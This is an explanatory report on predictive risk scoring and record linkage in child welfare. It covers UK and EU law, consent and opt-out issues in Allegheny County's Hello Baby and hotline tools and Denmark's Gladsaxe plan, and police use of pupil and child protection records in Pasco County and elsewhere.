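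England's duty has a low threshold, like Scotland's, because "welfare" is nearly as broad as "wellbeing". It has some of the clarity that the judges found missing from the Scottish duty, including an explicit exception for harm to the child and a clear rule on confidentiality. In the draft guidance, officials also advise organizations to tell families, when it is safe, what they have shared. It is debatable whether this is enough, because advice is weaker than a statutory right to be told.

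The remedy would also differ, because courts can strike down an Act of the Scottish Parliament that breaches Convention rights but can only declare an Act of the UK Parliament incompatible, which leaves it in force until Parliament changes it. Courts could still rule that a particular council's use of records was unlawful, so a mass scoring system is a more likely target for legal challenge than the duty itself.

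### The single child identifier

The 2026 Act also lets ministers choose an identifying number for every child and require agencies to include it in their records when this is likely to help someone's safeguarding or welfare work. Agencies could leave the number out if including it would harm the child more than omitting it, or if they did not know it and finding it would cause unreasonable delay.

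The number is not yet compulsory. The government began a pilot in Wigan in April 2025 and planned wider ones from April 2026, using the NHS number, according to *Better care for children*, a page from its digital roadmap. The Department for Education's *Delivering the children's social care reset* (2026) schedules the regulations and a code of practice for autumn 2028, but only if the pilots give officials confidence in the benefits, cost, security and governance.

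One subsection limits the requirement to include the number to cases where doing so is likely to help safeguarding directly, and not through "a trial, study, audit or any other indirect means". The Act therefore doesn't require agencies to add the number so that a developer can train a model, although they may have another legal basis for adding it. Looking up a reported child's records is much closer to direct help. If agencies add the number for casework, it will still be in the files if somebody later wants to link them for a model, but that use will need its own justification.

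### Automated decisions and the government's position

Since February 2026, the UK has had looser rules on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Organizations can make significant decisions this way if they tell the person, let them respond and challenge the decision, and provide human review on request. Decisions that use sensitive information, such as health or ethnicity, still face stricter limits and generally require explicit consent or a legal basis involving substantial public interest.

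The rules on automated decisions do not cover a score shown to a hotline worker if the worker has a real say in the decision. Whether the worker has a real say is less certain when the system sets a default. Allegheny's staff overrode the default of investigating in nearly one in five cases, and an English council with a similar default would need similar evidence that its workers have a real say. The rules would probably apply if the council's software closed low-scoring referrals before anyone read them.

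The UK government has neither banned nor endorsed predictive models for children's social care. In March 2026, the Department for Education's *AI and Technology in Children's Social Care* asked councils what technology they were using and acknowledged that officials had "limited information". Its examples were mostly transcription tools and chatbots, though its definition of AI included systems that make predictions. It also asked about "single views", screens that bring together a child's data from several agencies, and whether these included education, youth justice and police data. A council that has built a single view has already done much of the data linkage that a risk model would need.

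The main official advice for councils that want to build a model is still the Department for Education's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024). It is voluntary and covers each step from defining the problem to retiring the tool, with an ethics check before the design stage. More advice may follow, as Social Finance's *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026) describes discussion groups that ran from June to October 2026 as a way to inform guidance and policy.

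Some family lawyers want councils to adopt predictive AI more slowly. 4PB's *Predictive AI in children’s social care* (2026) summarizes an article by the barrister Baljinder Bath, who accepts that the technology could do good but warns that careless use could harm marginalized groups in particular. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Councils have the same duty, so an English council has a clearer legal reason to test error rates by race than a recipient of the US federal grants.

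### Bans and delayed duties under the EU's AI Act

Child protection scores could fall under the ban on social scoring in the EU's AI Act of 2024, although the Act does not name them. The ban has applied since February 2025. It covers AI that rates people over time by their social behavior or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to where the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behavior.

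In guidelines published that month, the European Commission gave the example of a public authority that profiles families to find vulnerable children, using parents' unemployment, mental health and behavior in several settings. The authority then singles out families for inspection and removes children even over minor lapses, such as missed medical appointments. A hotline tool that only helps staff decide which reports to investigate is much less extreme. But each outside source a developer adds makes it easier to argue that the first part of the ban applies, especially if the record has little to do with a child's safety.

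The Act also bans predicting whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. An agency in the EU that used a model like the one from New South Wales to identify ten-year-olds likely to offend could well break this rule. The ban exempts tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

The "high-risk" category, one level below the bans, allows a system under conditions such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. It includes tools public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, and some tools police use to estimate who may become a victim of crime. A model that decides which families get social support would probably qualify. One that only prioritizes investigations is harder to classify, because an investigation is not a service a family applies for.

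The high-risk duties for these systems will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. The European Parliament voted 423 to 57 in June 2026 for the amendments that delayed them (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026), and the changes took effect on July 27 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The amendments also give developers a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, which should make it easier to test error rates by ethnicity (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

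EU data protection law already applies, including its limits on automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, those limits may apply to a child welfare risk score that hotline workers nearly always follow, even if the workers make the final decision.

### Adding suspensions to a hotline score

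Suppose a neighbor reports that a nine-year-old boy is often left alone at night. His school suspended him twice last term, and the child welfare agency wants to include suspensions in its risk score.

| What the agency wants to do | United States | England |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the school about this boy | Needs a parent's written consent, a court order or a specific emergency, unless the agency is already legally responsible for him | School must answer if it thinks the information is relevant and may help, unless sharing would harm him more |
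| Train a model on past suspensions | Possible with properly de-identified records; identifiable ones need an exception that fits | Possible with a lawful basis, a compatible purpose and safeguards |
| Score every reported child automatically | No FERPA exception clearly fits | Arguable if the council can show necessity |
| Score every pupil in the area | Very unlikely without parents' consent | Very hard to justify as proportionate |

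In the United States, the hotline worker could phone the school, and a teacher could describe what they had seen of the boy. The school could disclose his suspensions if it judged that he faced a significant threat and that the agency needed the records to protect him. But an automatic search would retrieve the records before anyone at the school had made that judgment. Asking his parents for consent first would delay the response and might warn someone who was hurting him. If a court later placed the boy in foster care, his caseworker could get his whole school file. Allegheny's developers gave other reasons for leaving school records out of their tool, but these rules would also have been a serious obstacle.

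An English council may already have a pupil's suspension record, because head teachers must tell it about every suspension. Its education staff received that information for another purpose, but safeguarding counts as a compatible purpose if social care staff want to reuse it, and the likely lawful basis is public task. If the suspension was for an alleged assault, or if the notes mention the pupil's autism, the council also needs one of the extra justifications for using sensitive information.

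The council would then have to show that it needs suspensions in the score. It could compare versions of the model with and without them, both for children of the boy's age and for teenagers. If school records predicted removals at age nine as poorly as they predicted offending at age ten in New South Wales, the council would have little reason to search the boy's suspensions automatically, although a social worker could still ask about them.

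## Whether families know and can refuse

An English council that met this test could use the boy's suspensions without asking his parents, who might object strongly if they found out. An agency can have legal permission to use a record even if the people in it don't know about the use or wouldn't agree to it.

An agency can tell families that it scores them but give them no choice. It can use an opt-out, called "passive consent" in research ethics, and score every family that doesn't refuse. Or it can use an opt-in and score only families that explicitly agree.

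### Information given on a clinic's terms

People tell doctors things they would not tell the police, because they expect doctors to use the information for treatment. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum based her theory of privacy, contextual integrity, on expectations like this. Her *Privacy in Context* (2010) analyzes any flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any of these can violate privacy, even if the sender shared the information freely.

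A new mother in Pittsburgh, for example, may tell hospital staff whether she plans to breastfeed, and her answer goes into the birth record. Deborah Daro's *Hello Baby Ethical Review* (2019) listed that answer among the predictors for Hello Baby, Allegheny County's program for newborns. The answer therefore also goes to a human services department, which uses it to estimate the chance that a court will remove her baby. By contrast, a teacher who calls the hotline about a bruise is following a rule that most parents know about.

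Nissenbaum's theory treats consent as only one of the terms on which information can move, so it does not require consent for every new use. A new flow of information can be justified if it serves important values better than the old one did. The agency would therefore have to show that linking the records meets this test, but parents would not have a right to refuse under the theory.

A parent's consent also leaves other people out. A newborn cannot consent, and a 15-year-old might object to a use of discipline records that a parent has accepted. An abused child may need a search that the abuser would refuse. Hello Baby's predictors included the months the baby's father had spent in jail, but the county hands out its opt-out card at the birth hospital and mails another to the family's home, so a father who lives elsewhere may never see one.

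### How refusals change a model

The main argument against asking for consent is that abusive parents could refuse. Suppose 10,000 families have one child each, and 1,000 of the children will be harmed. If 2,000 families refuse and their children face a 20% risk of harm, a model that scores only consenting families leaves out 400 of the 1,000 children who will be harmed.

| | Children | Later harmed | Risk |
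| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family agrees | 8,000 | 600 | 7.5% |
| Family refuses | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

Suppose the model has records for only 600 of 1,000 harmed children. Its sensitivity across all 1,000 can't exceed 60%, and if it flags 40% of the 600, it identifies 240, or 24% of the total.

Refusals can also distort what the model learns. Suppose 500 of the children have a parent who was recently in jail, and 100 of those 500 will be harmed, a risk of 20%. If the families of 60 harmed children and 140 others refuse, the training data will include only the other 300, of whom 40 were harmed. The model would then estimate the risk at about 13%, which is too low, for every similar child it scored.

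Both results depend on how many families refuse and which ones. If only 200 refused, at the same 20% risk, the model would miss 40 harmed children instead of 400. Parents who refuse may also be no more dangerous than other parents. Rosalind Edwards and colleagues surveyed more than 800 UK parents for *Data linkage for early intervention in the UK* (2023) and found less trust in data linkage among Black parents, lone parents, younger parents and those in larger households. These parents have reasons unrelated to hiding abuse for distrusting agencies, but their refusals would still skew the data.

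A family that refuses a score is still visible to teachers, doctors and neighbors, who can call the hotline. This is less reassuring when the child is a baby. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) reports that in half of the cases in which abuse or neglect killed or seriously injured a child, nobody had ever referred the family. This is the county's best argument for scoring newborns. But universal scoring would not have found most of the children who died, because only 23% of accidental, violent and maltreatment deaths were among the babies with the top 5% of scores.

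### Consent after a hotline call

Parents cannot refuse a score from Allegheny's hotline tool. The county commissioned an ethical analysis of the tool from Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a social work scholar at the University of California, Berkeley. The county later described them as independent, but the developers' report, reprinted in Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), names both as members of the consortium that won the contract to build the tool.

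Dare and Gambrill accepted that meaningful consent is difficult, and perhaps impossible, when agencies combine records and reuse them for new purposes. Some people had no real choice about giving the information in the first place, because the law required it or because they needed a service. Dare and Gambrill nonetheless thought scoring was acceptable after a hotline call, for these reasons:

- The call gives the agency some reason to look into this particular family.
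- The agency searches far fewer families than it would if it scored every birth.
- If staff could already look up the records, the tool is a more effective way of doing something they were allowed to do.

The first reason is the strongest, since nobody expects an agency to ask a parent's permission before looking into an allegation of abuse. The last is weaker. Dare and Gambrill made it depend on whether a diligent screener could have found the same information. Even if a screener could have, one with limited time might open one file on the father, whereas the software searches the history of every identified person on every referral. A parent could reasonably accept the screener's search but object to the software's.

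They also called for protocols on using information about people who are not the main concern of the call, such as another adult in the home. The county replied that neither consent nor these people's privacy was relevant, because the tool used only data that the county already had the right to use and screeners could already see. The county thus explained why it was permitted to use the data, but it left open the question of whether people agreed to that use and set out no protocol for the other adults. Parents are unlikely to learn their score from the investigator who visits them, because investigators never see it.

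### Hello Baby's opt-out

Dare and Gambrill had contrasted the hotline tool with scoring every child at birth, when they saw "no independent reason" to set aside the usual assumptions about consent. In September 2020 the county began scoring every newborn with the Hello Baby model, which estimates the chance that a child will be removed from home before age three. Families with high scores are offered voluntary help, such as diapers, home visits and sometimes rent.

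California's social services department called universal scoring "unethical" and an overreach by government, according to *Cutting through the spin about predictive analytics in child welfare* (2022), a critique by NCCPR, an advocacy group that opposes much of current child protection practice.

The county's 2020 FAQ says parents get an opt-out postcard in the hospital and another at home once the county has an address from the birth record. They then have two weeks to opt out, which they can also do online or by phone. Software scores the remaining babies about four to six weeks after birth. NCCPR describes only the two postcards as chances to refuse, omitting the online and phone options, but it is right that families can refuse only for a limited time. After scoring, a family can turn down services but can't opt out of the score.

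Families who refuse the score can still get the services. Michael Veale, a digital rights researcher at University College London and one of two ethics reviewers for the program, argued in his *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families* (2019) that the model should not be the only way in, because some families wish to avoid data collection. The county kept referrals from hospitals and community agencies, and parents can also ask for help themselves.

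Daro, the other reviewer, wrote that passive consent is appropriate only if the risk is minimal and getting written agreement is not practical. She said the county would need either to get approval from an institutional review board (a committee that checks the ethics of research) or to justify not asking parents to opt in. Allegheny County DHS answered in its *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020) that running the model "commits clients to nothing" and that the county had no such board.

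NCCPR concludes that the opt-out fails Daro's test. Daro did not draw that conclusion herself, and wrote that the model itself added no risk or surveillance. Her claim is defensible for the score alone, but she also warned that home visitors might watch high-risk families more closely and report more of them. The county's argument about practicality is weaker. Hospital staff already give every mother a handout, so they could presumably also give her a form to sign.

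A county official, Amy Malen, gave a more practical reason in Pittsburgh Magazine's *A Helping Hand for New Parents in Allegheny County*. She said few people opt in to anything because they do not read the notice telling them to check a box. But parents who don't read an opt-in notice probably don't read an opt-out notice either, so their silence is poor evidence that they agree.

The available accounts, including Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby Update* (2023) and the 2025 paper by Vaithianathan and colleagues, do not report how many families opted out. Daro had advised the county to track the number and characteristics of parents who did. The update reports that no family had objected to being contacted, but accepting a text message does not mean agreeing to be scored.

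The same update reports 6,218 flagged families among 30,682 births, or 20.3%, and the model is meant to flag the top 20%. This hints that refusals are rare, because the share would probably be lower if many high-risk families had opted out. The evidence is weak, though, because the county's total may exclude babies whose parents opted out.

According to the FAQ for parents, the county would not keep the model's scores on file, electronically or on paper. But in its response to reviewers, published the same year, the county said that scores would stay inside its data warehouse and that it would keep those databases permanently, for research and validation, for everyone it scored. Only analysts can see the scores, but a parent who relied on the FAQ made a decision based on wrong information.

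Veale also worried about later uses and asked for a binding public pledge. The county promised in the FAQ that it would never use the scores in child protection investigations. NCCPR predicts that the county will abandon this promise the first time a child with a high score dies. Nobody can know whether it will, but an FAQ promise is easier to withdraw than a law. Officials elsewhere have already used school records to compile secret police lists of pupils.

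In September 2023 the county introduced a version of the model that does not need birth records, so that staff could reach families sooner. Wiseman (2024), in *Targeting Support to Families at Greatest Risk*, reports that the county scores newborns every week and now identifies some families before the birth, using hospital records of prenatal visits. A postcard handed out after the birth comes too late for those families to refuse. Wiseman does not say whether they get an earlier notice.

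Even a family that knows it can refuse may feel unable to. The county expected about 40% of families in the most intensive tier to have an open child protection case when the baby was born. A mother with an open case could easily fear that refusing would count against her. In its response, the county said its "current thinking" was that refusing would not. Daro suggested that the county might automatically refer such parents to the intensive tier if they opted out, which would make refusing a reason to contact them.

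### Explaining the score to a parent

Allegheny County DHS wrote a script for the outreach workers who call flagged families, *Answers for Parents about the Predictive Risk Model* (2020). Its answer to "Why are you calling me?" is that the county can't afford to offer the services to every new parent and is offering them to "select families". That answer doesn't mention risk, and a separate question covers how the county selected the family.

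Daro thought workers should explain in general terms what information the county had used. But she was not sure how anyone could fully explain the model to most families when they enrolled, beyond telling them that they had faced challenges in the past. This is a problem for any consent procedure, because if staff can't explain the model to parents who have already agreed to talk, parents are unlikely to understand it from a postcard.

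A parent might want to know how often the model is wrong. About 20% of babies with scores in the top 5% entered care within three years, and they made up 54% of all the babies who did. (The 2025 paper gives both figures but swaps their labels.) So about four in five families in the top 5% would not have lost their child in that time. Such errors matter less when a high score leads to an offer of diapers than they would if it led to an investigation.

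### Gladsaxe's points system

Gladsaxe, a Danish municipality near Copenhagen, planned to search public records for vulnerable children without waiting for anyone to report them. Jacob Mchangama and Hin-Yan Liu (2018) described its points system in a *Foreign Policy* article. A parent's mental illness counted for 3,000 points, a missed doctor's appointment for 1,000, unemployment for 500 and a missed dental appointment for 300. The Danish government wanted to extend the approach nationwide.

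The plan gave parents no say over the score, and the authorities halted it after public objections in 2018. The European Commission later gave an example of banned social scoring that closely resembles the plan.

| | Allegheny hotline tool | Hello Baby | Gladsaxe plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reason to score a family | Someone called about a child | A baby was born | The family had children |
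| Can parents refuse the score? | No | Yes, until the software runs | No |
| What a high score can lead to | An investigation | An offer of voluntary services | Contact from social services |

Allegheny's hotline tool scores families only after an allegation, and Hello Baby lets families refuse. Gladsaxe's plan had neither feature, which made it harder to defend. Like Hello Baby, it was meant to provide early help, but that evidently wasn't enough to win the public over. One halted plan can't show which feature mattered most to Danish parents, who may have objected mainly to having a missed dental appointment count against them.

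### What parents and caseworkers say

Before launching Hello Baby, Allegheny County held discussions with families and service providers about how comfortable they were with this use of data. The county DHS's *Community Engagement* (2020) says the discussions began in 2017 and all the input went into developing the program. Because they were consultation rather than research, they can't show how common any view was.

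Anna Brown and colleagues (2019) ran workshops with 83 people, including families involved in child welfare, agency staff and service providers. Participants were uncomfortable with algorithmic decisions largely because they already distrusted the child welfare system. The resulting paper, *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, suggests more transparency and better communication. Two of Brown's colleagues on the study, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, also built Allegheny's tools, which may have made them more inclined to see the problem as poor communication.

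*Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare* (Stapleton et al., 2022) describes seven workshops with 35 people who had been through the child welfare system or worked in it. Participants feared that risk models would repeat or worsen existing problems, and they proposed other uses of data as well as low-tech alternatives. Giving families clearer information about the models would not resolve those concerns. Neither this study nor the previous one used a random sample, and neither included enough young people to compare their views with those of parents.

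Parents who use Hello Baby seem to like it. In its 2023 update, the county reported that the independent evaluators found clients uniformly felt safe asking for help. The evaluators' later summary, Lery and Benatar's *Hello Baby* (2026), draws on interviews with 81 key informants and focus groups with 40 parents. But clients are people who accepted the offer, so their satisfaction reveals little about those who ignored the calls.

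The staff who use the hotline score also have doubts about it. In an early survey by Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm the county hired, half of the call screeners were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately, and 72% thought a score occasionally seemed wrong. They worried that it couldn't account for a family's circumstances, such as services that were already helping. The percentages are consistent with a group of 18, so each screener's answer probably moved the results by more than five percentage points.

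### Whether fear keeps families away

Parents who worry about being recorded are easy to find, but it is much harder to show that this worry changes what they do. The county's own update describes a mother, Latasha, who told hospital staff that she was struggling with food and child care, then wondered whether she had said too much and might lose her children.

Carrie Lippy and colleagues (2020) asked survivors of partner violence about their own past behavior. Over a third of the 2,462 people surveyed, all of whom had contacted a US domestic violence hotline, said that mandatory reporting laws had made them less likely to seek help. These are self-reports, and a law that requires professionals to make a report is a more direct threat than a database.

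Families who fear child protection may often keep using services but say less. For *Concealment and Constraint* (2019), the sociologist Kelley Fong interviewed 83 low-income mothers in Providence, Rhode Island. Despite this fear, they generally kept using clinics, schools and other services, but they concealed hardships and details of their home lives. If linking records has this effect, attendance counts will look normal while doctors and the risk model both lose the most useful information.

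In *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014), Sarah Brayne used national surveys of young Americans and found that those who had been stopped by police, arrested or jailed were less likely than similar people to use hospitals, banks, formal jobs and schools, all of which keep records. They were no less likely to volunteer or take part in religious groups, which mostly don't keep records. This suggests that they were avoiding record-keeping institutions in particular, although a conviction can also shut people out of jobs and bank accounts.

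Linking two databases can keep people away from a service that isn't part of the link. The most convincing evidence comes from US immigration enforcement. From 2008, a program called Secure Communities linked local police records to a federal database to check the immigration status of everyone police arrested, starting at different times in different places. In *Fear and the Safety Net*, Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang found that Hispanic citizens became less likely to take up food stamps and health insurance after the program began, even though citizens can't be deported. They found little change in cities that limited their cooperation with the program.

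Schools and police may lose contact with families in the same way. Thomas Dee and Mark Murphy's *Vanished Classmates* (2020) found that Hispanic enrollment fell by nearly 10% within two years where local police formed partnerships with immigration authorities, though some of those families probably moved away. Elisa Jácome found that Hispanic residents of Dallas reported more crimes after the federal government narrowed its immigration enforcement priorities in 2015.

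Losing a child is as frightening as deportation, so a similar effect on parents is plausible. The size of that effect is unknown, because these studies concern a different threat and families who may have had relatives at immediate risk. Hello Baby's figures don't settle the matter, because although only 38% of the families it flagged by June 2023 had enrolled, Lery and Benatar report that by 2023 staff had failed to reach about a fifth of top-tier families and a third of middle-tier ones. Enrollment also rose from 24% to 37% after the county centralized its outreach, and staff said offers of diapers and formula helped persuade parents. At least some of the reluctance therefore depended on how staff approached families.

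The county extended the program in stages, from the Mon Valley to its eastern section and then countywide in October 2022. Researchers could therefore test directly whether parents began to avoid prenatal visits and babies' checkups as the program arrived, by comparing attendance across those areas and allowing for the pandemic.

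## When police use school and child protection records

Parents have more reason to fear linked records where police can also use them. In a hotline tool, a child's absences, a suspension and violence at home all raise the estimated risk that the child will come to harm. A police force can use the same facts to estimate whether the child will commit a crime. That second estimate has some basis, since records of abuse and neglect helped predict later offending in Milwaukee. But a social worker and a police officer will probably respond to a high score very differently.

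### Pasco County's list of pupils

In 2011 Chris Nocco, the sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, started a program called intelligence-led policing, which focused deputies on people his office expected to commit crimes. The public learned how the program worked only in 2020, when the Tampa Bay Times published two investigations. In the second, the newspaper revealed that the sheriff's office kept a secret list of schoolchildren.

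The office drew on three sets of records. The school district paid the office $2.3 million a year to station 32 deputies in middle and high schools, and gave it access to the district's Early Warning System, which tracks every pupil's grades, attendance and behavior. The state's Department of Children and Families let police search its child welfare database, including case notes and abuse histories, to investigate abuse and find missing children. The sheriff's own files recorded which children had run away or broken curfew, and who their friends were.

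The office combined these records to rate each child in 16 categories as "on track", "at risk", "off track" or "critical". An 82-page manual set out the criteria. Northcutt (2025), a state appeals judge, later summarized them in *Cair Florida, Inc. v. Nocco, Sheriff of Pasco County*.

| Group in the manual | What the office considered |
| --- | --- |
| Educational risk factors | Grades, credits earned, absences, discipline referrals |
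| "Criminogenic" risk factors | Age at first arrest, type of crime, convictions, drugs or alcohol, truancy and curfew warnings, times as a crime victim, delinquent friends, running away, custody disputes, gang membership |
| Adverse childhood experiences | Physical, emotional or sexual abuse, physical neglect, violence or substance abuse at home, a household member in jail or prison |

Many of these items also appear in child welfare risk models. A girl whose father beat her could have the same assault counted twice, once as abuse and once as a crime against her.

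The thresholds for an "at risk" rating were low. A single D grade or three absences in a quarter was enough. Three days is under 7% of a 45-day quarter, below the 10% that England counts as persistent absence. *Using Student Data to Identify Future Criminals* (Lieberman, 2020) reports that one discipline referral in a quarter was also enough, and that meeting any of these criteria could put a pupil on the list. That can't be the whole rule, because the sheriff's office said the list had 420 names, out of more than 30,000 pupils in the schools it covered, and far more than 1.4% of teenagers must have had a D or missed three days.

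The office did not tell the children or their parents. The school superintendent, Kurt Browning, and the principals of two high schools had not known that the office used school data to identify possible future criminals. When Browning found out, he was not concerned, because the district's agreement required the sheriff to use the data for "official law enforcement purposes", though almost anything a sheriff does with data could meet that condition.

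One mother, Tammy Ingram, asked whether her older children were on the list, and the office replied that the records were confidential. The office told the Tampa Bay Times that about five parents had asked and that it gave them the records once they proved who they were. Ingram said nobody had asked her for proof of identity.

### The sheriff's account

The sheriff's office said it used the list only to help school deputies offer pupils "mentorship" and "resources". Its examples were a program that took children fishing and another that gave clothes to those in need. It said the list also identified pupils at risk of self-harm, substance abuse or becoming victims, and that only the school deputies and one analyst could see it.

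The manual supports only part of this. It mentions none of those other risks, and in five places it describes finding children who are likely to become criminals. Under the manual, school deputies were to look for "the seeds of criminal activity" in what pupils told them. According to Student Privacy Compass, they were also expected to gather information on the friends of "priority offenders" and to request a truancy check when one of these pupils was absent. One deputy's performance review praised him for filing nearly two dozen intelligence reports on at-risk pupils. Deputies may well have been sincere in both mentoring pupils and gathering intelligence, but pupils who trust a deputy as a mentor will tell him things they would not tell a detective.

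The sheriff's office gave a different account in a 2021 Associated Press story carried by Florida Politics. It said the school district had flagged some 20,000 pupils as at risk, and that the office had narrowed these to about 330 who had also had dealings with its deputies. School employees helped choose the 330, and sheriff's staff could see only that the district had flagged a pupil, not why.

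This would explain why the list was so short. It also suggests that the school data had little effect on who was listed, since filtering by contact with deputies cut 20,000 names to 330. The office could probably have drawn up a similar list from its own files alone.

According to the same statement, the list included only pupils who had committed a crime. That claim is harder to believe, because a child can have dealings with deputies as a victim or a runaway, and Northcutt concluded from the criteria that the office did not require a conviction.

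The office defended the science by citing a 2015 study that found young people with several childhood traumas were more likely to become serious, violent offenders. David Kennedy, a criminologist whose research the manual cites, called the link between childhood trauma and crime "extremely weak" and said he expected that most children selected this way would never get into serious trouble.

### Federal inquiries and a new agreement

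In April 2021 the US Department of Education began investigating whether the district had broken federal privacy law. Student Privacy Compass had already concluded that the sheriff's use of the records breached both that law and the district's contract. The department does not appear to have announced an outcome.

On May 4, 2021, the Pasco County school board unanimously approved new terms for sharing information with the sheriff's office, according to the district's announcement, *Pasco schools and sheriffs office update agreement regarding information sharing is approved* (2021). School deputies lost access to the Early Warning System and to pupils' grades, attendance and discipline records. The sheriff's office had said that deputies saw only a flag, but the decision to remove their access to grades suggests they could see more.

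The Associated Press (2021) reported that under the new terms, a sheriff's analyst on the district's threat assessment team could still review pupil data, and the sheriff's office could still get it in emergencies such as a child abduction. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group that opposed the program, objected that the board had voted without public notice. The group got the revised text only through a records request.

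The Justice Department also investigated the district, but its inquiry "eventually shifted" to the treatment of disabled pupils, according to Disability Scoop's *Justice Department* (2024). Its findings, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Pasco County Schools Investigation* (2024), cover the school years from 2018–19 to 2021–22. The department concluded that schools had routinely suspended disabled pupils, or referred them to law enforcement, for behavior that proper support could have addressed. Staff removed one autistic sixth grader from class three times in under a month without following the behavior plan that gave him breaks and headphones. The letter does not rule on the sheriff's list. But for part of that period the sheriff's criteria included discipline referrals, so a school's failure to support a child could have counted as a sign of future crime. (The district replied that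 it had met the requirements of federal special education law in those years.)

### The suit over public records

Between April and June 2021, the Florida branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR) asked the sheriff's office for information about its lists, including anonymized data on race, disability and school. The office refused to release the data, and CAIR sued in September 2022 (Levett, 2022, *Civil Rights Groups Sue for Public Records*).

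In spring 2023 the office announced that it had ended the intelligence-led policing program and would hand over the records. The case continued over legal fees. In May 2025 the appeals court ruled that the office had withheld the records unlawfully and owed CAIR its costs. Northcutt noted that the office had refused to release anything on grounds of confidentiality, but apparently no longer considered itself bound by confidentiality once the program was over. The court did not decide whether it was lawful for the sheriff to make the list.

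### The separate program of home visits

The pupil list was separate from the sheriff's Prolific Offender program, though the two are easy to confuse. Both were part of intelligence-led policing, along with a third program, Focused Deterrence, according to a letter from the PASCO Coalition (2023), a group of organizations that campaigned against all three.

For the Prolific Offender program, the office scored people of any age on three years of arrests and suspected offenses in the county. It added points for appearing repeatedly in police reports, even as a victim or witness, but did not use school grades. The office named the 100 active people with the most points as prolific offenders, and deputies then visited their homes again and again without evidence of a new crime. The Times found that one in ten of the people deputies targeted was a teenager.

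School deputies had also made hundreds of home visits to at-risk pupils in summer 2011. They offered families support, but also asked about local crimes and arrested children who had broken probation or curfew. The later lawsuit was not about these visits.

Four residents sued over the Prolific Offender visits in March 2021. Ellenbogen and McGrory describe the case of Robert Jones, whose teenage son was a target, in *Lawsuit*. Jones said that after he stopped letting deputies search his home, they arrested him for marijuana possession and child neglect. Both charges were later dropped. An arrest for child neglect could raise a family's score in a child welfare model, even though this one began with a police prediction about the son.

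The two sides settled in December 2024, just before trial. Under the Institute for Justice's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), the sheriff's insurance fund paid the plaintiffs $105,000. The sheriff confirmed that the visits had ended and agreed not to start a substantially similar program. The court kept the power to enforce the agreement.

Wilson (2024), writing for the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Case Closed*, calls this an admission that the program violated the Constitution. The agreement acknowledges that some visits went beyond the permission anyone has to knock on a door and interfered with family life. But it also records that the sheriff denies liability and that the court had found the written policies not unconstitutional on their face. It does not mention school or child welfare records, so it would not stop a sheriff from compiling a new list of pupils. The main obstacles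 to that are the revised agreement with the district and federal privacy law.

### Saint Paul, Florida's portal and Bristol

Three other arrangements joined similar records, or would have, and gave police different roles.

| | Ramsey County and Saint Paul | Florida's school safety portal | Bristol's Think Family Database |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records | Planned to share data among schools, child protection, health services, police, housing and the prosecutor | Child welfare, juvenile justice, police and school incident records, tips, social media posts | Social care, school, police, housing, benefits and some health records |
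| Who could see them | The partner agencies | School threat assessment teams | Council staff, schools (in less detail) and, in 2020, police safeguarding staff |
| Use | Identifying young people likely to enter the justice system | Judging reported threats | Showing a family's history and, until 2023, scoring children's risk of exploitation |
| Status | Dissolved in 2019 before it began | Running | Running without the exploitation scores |

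**Saint Paul.** Elected officials from Ramsey County, Minnesota, the city of Saint Paul and the city's school district unanimously approved their agreement in 2018, according to the Twin Cities Innovation Alliance, which campaigned against it. They wanted to keep young people out of the justice system by spotting problems early. *When Data Is Misused*, a campaigner's account in Minnesota Women's Press, says the partners would have given children a risk score for future involvement with juvenile justice. So predicting offending was part of the Minnesota plan from the start, whereas in Pasco it was a later use of records kept for other reasons.

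Opponents feared that the project would profile children by race as "future criminals", according to the Star Tribune's *Ramsey County's big data plans come under fire as profiling* (2019). Their fear had some basis, since Minnesota's human rights department had identified 43 school districts in 2017 for discriminating in suspensions. Saint Paul's mayor and school superintendent called for a pause in early January 2019, and on January 28 the partners announced that they were dissolving the agreement. CBS News reported that a new partnership was already being developed. Before the agreement ended, the project had planned to ask every school district in the county to join, along with the cities of Maplewood and Roseville, according to its report to a funder, the Bush Foundation's *Grantee Learning Log*.

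After a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland in 2018, Florida's legislature ordered a single search tool for school safety, the Florida Schools Safety Portal. It went live on August 1, 2019 (Florida Department of Education, *Department of Education Announces the Florida Schools Safety Portal*, 2019). The state said schools would use the portal to evaluate reported threats, not to label pupils as potential threats. It also said that the portal stored nothing about race, religion, disability or sexual orientation, and that users had to complete training and sign agreements (Security Magazine, *Fla. Department of Education announces tool to improve school threat assessments*).

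A search that starts from a reported threat has a much clearer purpose than Pasco's list. But Florida law requires threat assessment teams to include someone with law enforcement expertise, so child welfare records can still reach an officer. A clear purpose also depends on staff judging carefully whether a pupil is a threat. In Pasco, the Justice Department found that staff had put disabled pupils through threat assessments without considering their disabilities. Officers then took some of them into custody for involuntary psychiatric treatment. The department's letter does not show that anyone used the portal in those cases.

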